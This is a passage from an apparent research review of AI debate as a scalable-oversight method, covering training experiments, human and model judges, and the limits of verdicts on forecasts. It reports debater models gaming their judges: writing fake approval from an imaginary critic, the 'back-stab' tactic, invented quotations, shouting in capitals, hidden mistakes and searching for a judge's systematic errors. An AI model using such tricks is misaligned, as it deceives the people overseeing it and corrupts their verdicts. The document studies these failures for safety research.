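If these rules work as intended, the most important thing to measure is how often true claims have stable arguments. Existing experiments mostly measure how often judges are right, which tells us little about how common stable arguments are. A judge might do well on questions about a story because several passages support each correct answer, but have to reject most correct answers in a field where the arguments are more sensitive.

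An experimenter could start with claims known to be true and ask a capable model to divide each into subclaims, then keep dividing those until a person can judge the pieces. The experimenter would check the subclaims against an answer key, calculate the sensitivity at every level, and count how many claims stay below the limit. Irving also required that the argument be compact and that the debater be able to answer every subclaim correctly. The experimenter should count each kind of failure separately, because better models might learn to answer more subclaims but couldn't make a claim stable if it has no stable argument.

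Whether an argument is stable enough depends on how many debates a developer can run. If the developer can run 1,000 debates per question and wants a 95% chance of catching a false answer, the sensitivity at each level can be at most about 6.9 for an argument with three levels, 2.6 for six levels and 1.8 for ten. A ten-level argument would therefore be too sensitive even if every claim depended on only two others, both of which had to be true.

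This kind of experiment doesn't require a skilled liar, so it avoids one of the main difficulties with earlier ones. The debater only has to find the best honest argument it can. If it finds a stable argument for a claim, that shows one exists, provided that any evidence it treats as independent is in fact independent. If it doesn't, a stronger model might still find one, so the measured share of claims with stable arguments is a minimum for the claims tested.

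Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if the pieces are independent. Experimenters could easily test this with examples where they know how the evidence was produced. If people often mistake related evidence for independent evidence, an argument could pass the test for stability and still be unsafe to trust.

Pfau suggested harder questions about mathematical proofs, such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. The dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which approach a textbook would naturally take. Pfau meant these questions to stand in for research advice, which also depends on taste and experience, and he found it unclear what independent evidence would look like. If honest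 debaters rarely found stable arguments for such questions, the new rules could still keep false answers from winning but would help little in supervising AI systems that advise on research.

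## Whether training to win leads debaters to the predicted strategies

The theory of debate describes players who have found the best strategies the rules allow. Trained models improve gradually, by repeating whatever has earned more reward than usual. They may stop improving well before they reach these strategies, or settle on an easier way to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* predicted that more skilled debaters would produce better verdicts, provided their ability to refute arguments grew along with their ability to make them. Three teams reported training experiments in 2026 that bear on whether this happens.

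### Debate training on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these experiments. A proposer writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and a critic argues that it is wrong. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles at once. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays the same throughout training. It votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the votes set the rewards. If six of the eight favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both players can reason privately before they write.

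On questions held back from training, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% when the proposer faced the judge without a critic. A model trained directly on the reference answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of these questions, so even the best debaters were only about eight points ahead of it.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain modest. They put more weight on the later part of training, when accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its peak with one. A developer who has no answer key cannot tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much more useful than one whose accuracy peaks and then falls.

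They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP is the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones scores 0.73. If it later accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 90% to 79%, but its score falls to 0.34. In the real runs, the score declined steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one.

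Slower training may also explain some of that stability. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. The models in the debate runs may therefore have had less time to find the judge's weaknesses. They still learned at least as much mathematics as the models in the other runs. A single-player run slowed by the same amount would separate the two explanations.

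Without a critic, the proposer used crude tricks. It began to write remarks approving its own work in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one of these problems, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, letter 8 has already been typed. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always typed next, so it counted only the possible sets of letters 1 to 7 still in the pile and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. The solution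 included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", where Bob is the critic, although this run had no critic. The judge accepted the solution. Anyone who noticed the error could explain it in a sentence, so this was judge hacking without obfuscation.

### What the critic learned, and what the word limit hides

With a critic present, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic changed more. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Because it was rewarded only for rejections, this happened even when its instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The judge usually worked through the solution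 and dismissed the quibbles.

All of this depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say that accuracy collapsed in the early runs, where the critic could win by length alone. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capitals and insisted that the judge had to rule against the solution. Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who may argue a bad case as long as the proposer's first answer improves. By that standard a critic may lie, but one that wins through emphasis and insistence is no longer testing the solution.

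The word limit covers critiques and rebuttals but not the solution, so the experiment could show only some kinds of obfuscation. A proposer could write a long wrong solution with a flaw that the critic cannot find. Everything after the solution came to at most 300 words, even in the longest version of the game, so the critic could not write a long obfuscated case against a correct solution, and the two sides could not argue over a claim through many levels of subclaims.

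A debate can also seem to have failed through obfuscation when the critic found a subtle error but lacked room to explain it. The wrong solution may win, and the transcript will look much the same as if nobody had found the error. The critic's private reasoning could distinguish these cases by showing whether the critic knew where the flaw was.

A separate test suggests that recognizing a correct solution and convincing a judge are quite different skills. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or its votes were too noisy. The critics in the main experiment were therefore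 probably far from optimal play.

### A weaker judge, and debaters told to lie

In another set of runs, the judge could not reason before voting and had to answer in fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. One critique helped, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy nearly to that of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

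The arguments got worse. Critics invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and proposers replied with their own accusations in capital letters. Rebuttals were useful largely because they could expose a bluff. This may explain why *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from them. Its critics were not trained to win and could agree with a correct solution, so they had less reason to bluff. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals with their normal judge, which could check the critic's claims without help.

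They then instructed the proposer to give a wrong final answer and hide a subtle mistake in its reasoning. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about skilled deception. The first lies were clumsy, and one solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Accuracy also recovered when there was no critic, so debate did not cause the recovery. Critics instructed to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild and leave the study of models that have learned to be deceptive to later work.

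### Why another team's critics fooled the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, used a similar game and got a less reassuring result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, arguing about the harder problems in MATH, a standard mathematics dataset. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. With the smaller judge, debate produced more correct solutions than training without a critic, but fewer than training on the correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart.

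The judges, however, became worse. In the four-turn version with the smaller judge, verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, for example as failing to meet "the standard of a complete proof". It also learned to agree with the solution in its first critique and then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this the *back-stab* strategy. The stronger judge's verdicts also deteriorated, but more slowly.

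It may seem odd that solutions improved while verdicts got worse. The explanation probably lies in how the proposer learns. Training compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the average, so the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong solutions. The hypothetical figures below assume that three quarters of solutions are correct:

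| State of the judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | Advantage of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 83% | 50 points |
| Misled by the critic | 20% | 2% | 40% | 18 points |
| Misled by the proposer | 98% | 98% | 74% | None |

The judge misled by the critic is wrong most of the time, but the proposer still learns to be right from its verdicts. The proposer learns nothing from the judge it misleads itself, even though that judge's verdicts are more accurate. In the report's terms, the critic's tricks damage completeness and the proposer's damage soundness. Training can tolerate only limited damage to completeness, because the proposer also learns nothing if the critic wins every time. That may be why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit.

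Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the task. They argue that the Qwen model could already solve and check most of the MATH problems, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A debater with little left to learn about the mathematics can improve its reward mainly by learning to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the models' parameters.

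Their own early runs suggest this is not the full explanation, because they also used problems that the model had not mastered, and the critic still took over when it could write as much as it liked. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, has no incentive to be honest and speaks last. All three were true in the main DeepMind experiment as well. But the two studies used different judges and different length limits. Critiques could run to 768 tokens (roughly 500 words) in the MATH experiment and 150 words in the DeepMind one. Running the MATH experiment with a 150-word limit would show how much the limit matters.

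Neither result is very secure. Wells and colleagues report results from a single random seed and say that they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. They suggest penalising critics for spurious objections, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but they do not know whether these changes would make the game robust or only reveal another way to exploit it.

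The two teams' evidence also leaves it unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. But Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment gained little from optimising the critic, and Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may do better than a trained one. A fixed critic might be enough when the proposer can only choose among arguments it already writes, but might fail once training has taught the proposer something new.

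### A failed test of the prover-estimator rules

Only one study has tried to train debaters under the newer rules, in which one debater breaks down a claim and the other estimates the probability of each part. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on QuALITY's reading questions. The prover divided a claim about the answer into subclaims, and the estimator, which could see the passage, gave each a probability. Larger commercial models made the final judgements.

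Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not translate into behaviour that training can reach, and describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale.

Guan and Hou's measurements support a narrower conclusion. If the incentives were flawed, the prover should have learned a dishonest strategy and earned more reward by using it. Instead, it hardly changed from the model it started as, and Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gave it 20 updates, and a penalty discouraged it from moving far from its starting point. Because the prover changed so little, the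 experiment cannot show which strategies the incentives would lead to.

The learners were also too weak for the task. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave estimates close to 50% at every level. An estimator that cannot judge claims about a passage it is given will not be able to judge claims that nobody can check. Reading-comprehension questions would be a poor choice even for better learners, because rereading the passage settles most disputes. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation and did not measure obfuscation.

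Guan and Hou also changed the game by training the estimator on the true answer to each subclaim, which a developer using debate would not have, and by basing the prover's reward partly on whether it reached the correct final answer. The experiment therefore does not test whether the original incentives work, but it does show a practical difficulty that the proofs leave out. When subclaims are incoherent, the final judgements become noisy, and neither player has a useful signal to learn from. Guan and Hou sensibly propose first making the final judgements reliable and training the estimator separately, then testing for obfuscation only once the players can learn.

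### What can be proved about learning from verdicts

Lechner and colleagues model the same problem mathematically. Their debaters do not know in advance which arguments the judge will accept, see one verdict per question, and never learn the true answer. The measure of success is how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

One of their examples shows how debaters can stop learning too soon. A question has two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument always produces the correct verdict, while the other lets the opponent choose the verdict. The proposer first picks an answer and an argument at random, and changes them only after losing. With probability 1/4, it picks the wrong answer and the argument that lets the opponent choose. If the opponent always concedes, the proposer never loses, so it keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

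If an opponent minimises its worst-case number of losses, conceding counts as optimal, because some arguments are irrefutable and in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure *regret*, which counts only the losses the opponent could have avoided. They prove that the proposer's mistakes cannot exceed the two players' total regret. An opponent that minimises regret would object in the example, and the proposer would make at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

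Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably avoid this problem, because the opponent would soon learn that objecting wins. But this only happens if the opponent tries objecting, and the critics in the DeepMind experiment often conceded at first.

A second theorem shows that, for some families of judges, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong on half of all questions, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth are wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. This theorem is harder to apply because its cooperative debaters share the goal of answering correctly, and developers want debate because they cannot assume that an AI system has this goal.

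Their result that wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes is more directly relevant, because wrong feedback adds far fewer mistakes in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels. Suppose a learner would make 10 mistakes before mastering a problem with perfect feedback. If 100 pieces of feedback are wrong, the total rises to about 140 in ordinary online learning, ignoring constant factors, but to the order of 1,000 for some debate problems. Cooperating debaters can always keep the total within a constant multiple of the higher figure. Small declines in a judge's reliability may therefore matter more than they appear to.

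None of these theorems limits how much computation the debaters can use, so they do not say whether training would produce obfuscated arguments.

### Why cheap tricks come first

Debaters seem likely to learn tricks that work on every question before they learn obfuscation. Kenton and colleagues saw a sign of this when they cut the training data to a fifth. The model trained on reference answers then did much worse on new questions than on familiar ones, but the gap was smaller for the model trained to please the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Every debate can reinforce a trick like using bold type, whereas an obfuscated argument has to be built from claims about a particular problem.

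Rare strategies may also never appear. Wells and colleagues' training run had 51,200 debates (512 per step for 100 steps). A tactic that the starting model uses once in a thousand debates would appear about 51 times, which gives training something to reinforce. A tactic that it uses once in a million debates has only a 5% chance of appearing at all, unless training on other things first makes it more likely. With best-of-50 sampling, even a one-in-a-thousand tactic has only a 5% chance of appearing among the samples.

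Obfuscation could develop gradually, though. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, each extra layer of claims halves the chance that a critic who is guessing will pick the false one. A proposer that happened to add a layer would win slightly more often, and training could build on that. This would require a judge who follows the argument closely enough for the extra layer to matter. If capital letters or an imaginary critic's approval can sway the judge, the proposer gains much less from hiding a flaw better.

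The absence of obfuscated arguments in these runs is weak evidence that training does not lead to them. In the more stable DeepMind runs, debaters seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through, judging by their results against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. That suggests training had settled, but there could be a much better strategy that no small change to their current one would reach.

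Wells and colleagues distinguish the rules and rewards, which determine where training can end up, from the prompts and starting weights, which influence which of those outcomes it reaches. This distinction suggests a more direct test. An experimenter could first teach a model to write obfuscated arguments from worked examples, and then train it on debate. If the habit disappeared, as the instruction to give wrong answers did, the rules would be discouraging obfuscation, at least for that judge and task. If it persisted and kept winning, this would show that debate rewards the strategy, even if ordinary training had not yet found it.

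## Whether today's judges can stand in for people facing far stronger debaters

Nobody can yet test people against debaters who argue far better than they do. Researchers therefore use today's debaters, and in all of the training experiments so far, they have also used a language model as the judge instead of a person. Either substitution could hide judge hacking, because a model may not have the weakness that a trick exploits in people, and today's debaters may not be capable enough to find the trick.

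### When an opponent protects the judge

A debater can change a judge's mind with reasons or with manipulation. Reasons favour the right answer because they depend on the facts. For example, a debater will usually find more quotations that support the right answer than the wrong one. Manipulation, such as a confident tone or sheer length, works about equally well for either answer. An experimenter can test whether a technique is manipulation by giving it to the honest debater in some debates and the dishonest debater in others, then checking whether the judge sides with whichever debater uses it.

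Supporters of debate expect the opponent to expose manipulation. But the judge has to assess the opponent's objection too, and a dishonest debater can also accuse an honest one of trickery. Suppose half of all claims are false and an opponent attacks every claim. If the judge accepts a sound attack with probability r and an unsound one with probability f, the judge's accuracy is

(r + 1 − f) / 2

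A judge who accepts 80% of sound attacks (r) and 20% of unsound ones (f) is right 80% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of both is right only half the time, however good the opponent is at finding flaws. More capable debaters could raise r by explaining real flaws more clearly, but they could also raise f by making false accusations more convincing, so debate improves only if r rises more than f.

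### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave the same techniques to both sides. Two models argued about a short detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches and could not invent evidence. The 369 participants, who had not read the story, each read one debate and chose who they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for being right.

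The experimenters wrote one plain debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical technique. The four techniques were anchoring (exploiting the weight people give to what they hear first), logical fallacies, technical-sounding jargon and extra length. They wrote two versions for each side and technique, which made 68 debates including the plain ones.

On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rhetoric sways human judges, but it doesn't show which techniques do.

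The experimenters also tried each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched its verdict to the rewritten side and none switched away from it. The 8.6-point figure therefore comes from techniques that had already worked on a model, and ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training would also select for techniques that win debates, and much more strongly, so the figure is not necessarily too high for trained debaters.

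A more serious limitation is that the other side's speeches stayed the same. When one debater introduced a false dilemma, the opponent still gave the rebuttal written for the plain version, so the false dilemma went unanswered. The experiment therefore measured how far unanswered manipulation moves a judge, but did not test whether a good response would remove the effect, which is what matters most for debate.

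If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out. Verdicts would then be noisier, but they would favour false answers only if the tricks worked better for the dishonest side. Liu and colleagues estimated a single average shift for both sides, so their estimate cannot show whether the tricks work better for the dishonest side.

Their judges were not very good at the task. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when that debater spoke second. Speaking order may explain the difference, but that debater spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the second pair of stories may have been harder.

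Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side with the added rhetoric. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Noticing rhetoric may help people resist it, but the experimenters asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

### Models in place of people

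*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares people and models on the same kinds of debate. It had 507 human participants across five experiments. In one of those experiments, the number of correct answers among 92 judges rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%).

The final accuracy is less impressive than the improvement. With 92 judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The consultancy group finished at 48.8%, but a nine-point difference between groups this small could easily be due to chance. That group also started at 51.3%, so it had fewer false beliefs to correct.

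Among models, the effect of debate depended on which model was judging. The models in this table received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
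| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate helped GPT-5.2 but harmed Gemma, so an experiment that used only one of them would have reached a conclusion that depended on which it used. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the models already knew the relevant facts from training, so they had little to learn from debate but could still be talked out of a correct answer. The human judges mostly didn't know those facts.

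The experimenters tried to make models more like mistaken people by instructing them to hold a false belief about the topic, but this did not produce consistent behaviour either. After a debate, the misinformed judges' accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. The experimenters had told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so some of the differences may reflect how each model balanced those instructions rather than how persuasive it found the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used similar methods and found that models given human personas judged more accurately than people did.

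If the developer intends to use a model as the judge, the model's weaknesses are the ones that matter, and it makes little difference whether people share them. It matters a great deal if the experiment is supposed to predict how people would judge. A proposer that writes an imaginary critic's approval into its own solution may fool a small model but seem absurd to a person, while a trick that relies on boredom or embarrassment might work only on people. An experiment with a model judge could therefore overstate the danger to human judges or miss it.

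Asking people to judge a sample of the same transcripts would be a fairly cheap way to check whether people and models make the same mistakes. Comparing average accuracy isn't enough, because people and models could have the same average and still have different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues came close to doing this check. They showed participants only debates that had swayed at least one model, and those debates swayed the participants too. But because participants saw none of the debates that failed this screening, we don't know whether the models' reactions predicted the human ones.

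### Persuasion without an opponent

AI systems can already out-persuade skilled people when no opponent argues the other side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people discussed a British policy question by text with either a model or a human persuader. Some of the humans were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the policy positions, had three weeks' notice and could earn large bonuses. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

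Eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve their results. The models normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the experimenters held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

The slower models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

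These experiments resemble consultancy more than debate. Nobody challenged the model's claims, and most of the conversations concerned policy opinions, which can't be scored as right or wrong. In a debate, the opponent could write just as quickly and point out false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore show that people need help against a fluent persuader, but they did not test whether an equally fluent opponent would provide it.

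Their results do raise a problem for debate experiments with human judges. In the persuasion experiments, an unrestricted model wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, whereas each of Carro and colleagues' debaters had 300 words. Such short debates may have removed much of AI persuaders' advantage over people, so good verdicts in them are weak evidence about longer debates. It is unclear how much of the advantage came from length, because the experimenters limited length and speed together.

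A developer could keep the word limit in real use to protect the judge. That would make the short experiments more relevant, but honest debaters would also have to fit their explanations within the limit.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not protect debate training, because the reward depends on the verdict the judge gives immediately after the debate.

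### Why current trends do not settle the matter

Two published trends, both from experiments with models that are now obsolete, seem to conflict. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated that oversight becomes less successful as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model widens.

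Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a set of games between a guard and an opponent who tries to defeat it. In debate, the judge is the guard. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role, so that the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games. The debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

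However, the debate results behind that estimate are more encouraging. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' rating stayed about the same however capable they were. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay steady because the debaters oppose each other, so an improvement on one side can offset an improvement on the other. If human judges stay as they are while AI debaters improve, this steady rating is more relevant than the 51.7% estimate, and it does not conflict much with the earlier finding that better debaters help.

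The flat line still cannot show what happens with much stronger debaters. Engels and colleagues' own model allows for a minimum general ability that a player must pass before its results at a game start to improve. Debaters not yet able to manipulate a judge would produce the same flat line as debaters whose strengths cancel out.

A made-up example shows how a steady trend could mislead. Suppose a judge starts at 70% accuracy, and each step in the debaters' ability adds two points because honest explanations improve. From the eleventh step onwards, manipulation also subtracts seven points per step. Accuracy rises to 90% at step 10, falls back to 70% by step 14 and reaches 40% by step 20. Measurements from the first ten steps would show only a straight upward line.

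A downward trend could also reverse. Weak judges may do badly now because the debaters cannot explain difficult material simply enough, and better debaters might learn to. A small decline among current models therefore does not prove that debate fails with much stronger ones.

A judge with a systematic bias can do worse than a coin toss, so accuracy could also fall below the estimated 51.7%. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment did worse than chance before the debate, partly because many of them began with false beliefs. A debater that knew a judge's false beliefs could choose arguments that relied on them.

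### Errors that debaters can search for

Even a judge who is almost always right may be unsafe, because the debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer. The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution. If that distribution is the questions people normally answer, trained debaters may lead the judge to very different questions, and the judge could get most of those wrong.

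A dishonest debater facing a judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions can search for a subclaim that the judge will get wrong. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about each subclaim, the debater has about a 10% chance of finding one among 10 subclaims, 63% among 100 and 95% among 300. The debater would have to recognise which subclaims the judge would get wrong, but a model trained on many of the judge's verdicts might learn to.

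Carro and colleagues credit a fuller version of this argument to *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026). According to their summary, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win debates that repeatedly divide a claim into smaller ones. An honest opponent cannot prevent this by leading the debate to the right subclaim, because the judge will get that subclaim wrong.

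The institute's post proposes a partial remedy. Alice defends a claim, and Bob may mark up to a share ε of all questions as ones on which he does not trust the judge. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong on any set of questions up to that share.

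As with the rules that require stable arguments, a true claim loses if it depends on a few judgements that Bob can mark. A reader of the post pointed out that this could be a severe problem, because the judgements that bear on one narrow question may be such a tiny share of all possible questions that Bob could mark every one of them.

Setting ε is also difficult, because many of the relevant questions have no known correct answers to check the judge's against. One reply in the discussion suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. Another option was to raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. That would give as much protection as possible while keeping debate useful, but it might not be enough.

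### Juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a diverse jury could make judge hacking harder. If each judge is wrong on 1% of questions and the errors are independent, a majority of three judges will be wrong on only about 1 question in 3,400. A dishonest debater would have to search through far more subclaims to find one that fools the majority.

Most of this benefit disappears if the judges share some of their errors. Suppose each of the three judges is wrong on 1% of questions. If all three are wrong together on 0.25% of questions and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 1 question in 375. On questions that mislead most people, a jury does worse than a single judge. If seven independent judges each have a 41% chance of being right, the majority is right only 31% of the time.

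Models from different developers can share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judging model called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Combining the judges did not significantly outperform the best single judge on any dataset. These models were scoring ordinary answers, with no debater trying to exploit them.

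Carro and colleagues tested juries on debates. When human judges decided by majority vote, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges in the pooled debate and deliberation data were right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate. Majority voting added about one point, and weighting by confidence added another three. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again made almost no difference.

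Juries of models did no better with seven members than with three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they were more likely to drop a right answer than a wrong one. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries drawn from several models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve juries made of seven copies of one model. The mixed juries also had varied personas, so the improvement may not be due to the different models. The experimenters did not test mixed juries that voted without discussion.

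The debaters in these experiments argued for fixed statements and could not look for errors that the jurors shared. The results therefore show how juries handle ordinary debates, but the theoretical argument for juries is about debaters who choose their claims to exploit the judge. A closer test would let the dishonest debater study a jury's past verdicts and choose among many possible subclaims. It would then measure how much longer the debater took to find a subclaim that fooled a mixed jury than one that fooled a single judge.

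## Claims that turn out false only after a long time

Even a jury whose members share no errors can judge only the evidence that exists when it votes, and for some claims the decisive evidence does not exist yet. A forecast that a policy will succeed within ten years can be checked only after the policy has had time to work. A software design may seem sound until months of use reveal a fault that depends on how thousands of later actions interact, though engineers can sometimes compress those months into days. Other outcomes can never be observed, such as how an epidemic would have gone under a plan that the government rejected.

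### The reward comes before the outcome

The judge's verdict sets the reward as soon as the arguments end, so an outcome ten years later cannot change it. Training therefore favours whichever forecast the judge finds more believable at the time. This follows from the order of events in the game, but nobody seems to have measured how much damage it does. In a debate about a settled question, the opponent can often produce a fact that the liar cannot explain away, but when the claim is a false forecast, the strongest evidence against it is not yet available.

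In the simplest case, which Irving and colleagues gave in 2018, debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. Kovařík and Carey give a more elaborate example, in which the debaters argue about whether an odd or even number of switches are on. As long as one switch stays hidden, the judge stays at 50%, because that switch is equally likely to make the total odd or even. In their model, a long enough debate would reveal the last switch, because the state of the world is settled before the debate begins. In a forecast, the fact that would settle the question does not exist yet, so the debaters cannot reveal it.

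The newer debate rules have a related gap because their proofs assume that a person can answer the final subclaim, and treat that answer as correct. But a person can give only an opinion on whether parliament will repeal a tax before 2036. Under the proofs' definitions, the debate then establishes what follows from people's opinions about the future, which may differ from what will happen.

### A ten-year health plan

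Suppose a health ministry asks whether a tax on sugary drinks would cut new cases of type 2 diabetes by at least 10% within ten years. Alice says it would, and Bob says it would not.

1. Alice divides her forecast into five claims. Parliament will keep the tax for ten years, shops will pass it on in their prices, customers will not switch to other sugary food, eating less sugar will lower the diabetes rate as much as past studies suggest, and no other change in diet will cancel the effect.
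2. Bob disputes the first claim. Alice replies that the opposition party has dropped its promise to repeal the tax. The judge can check this, and Bob accepts it.
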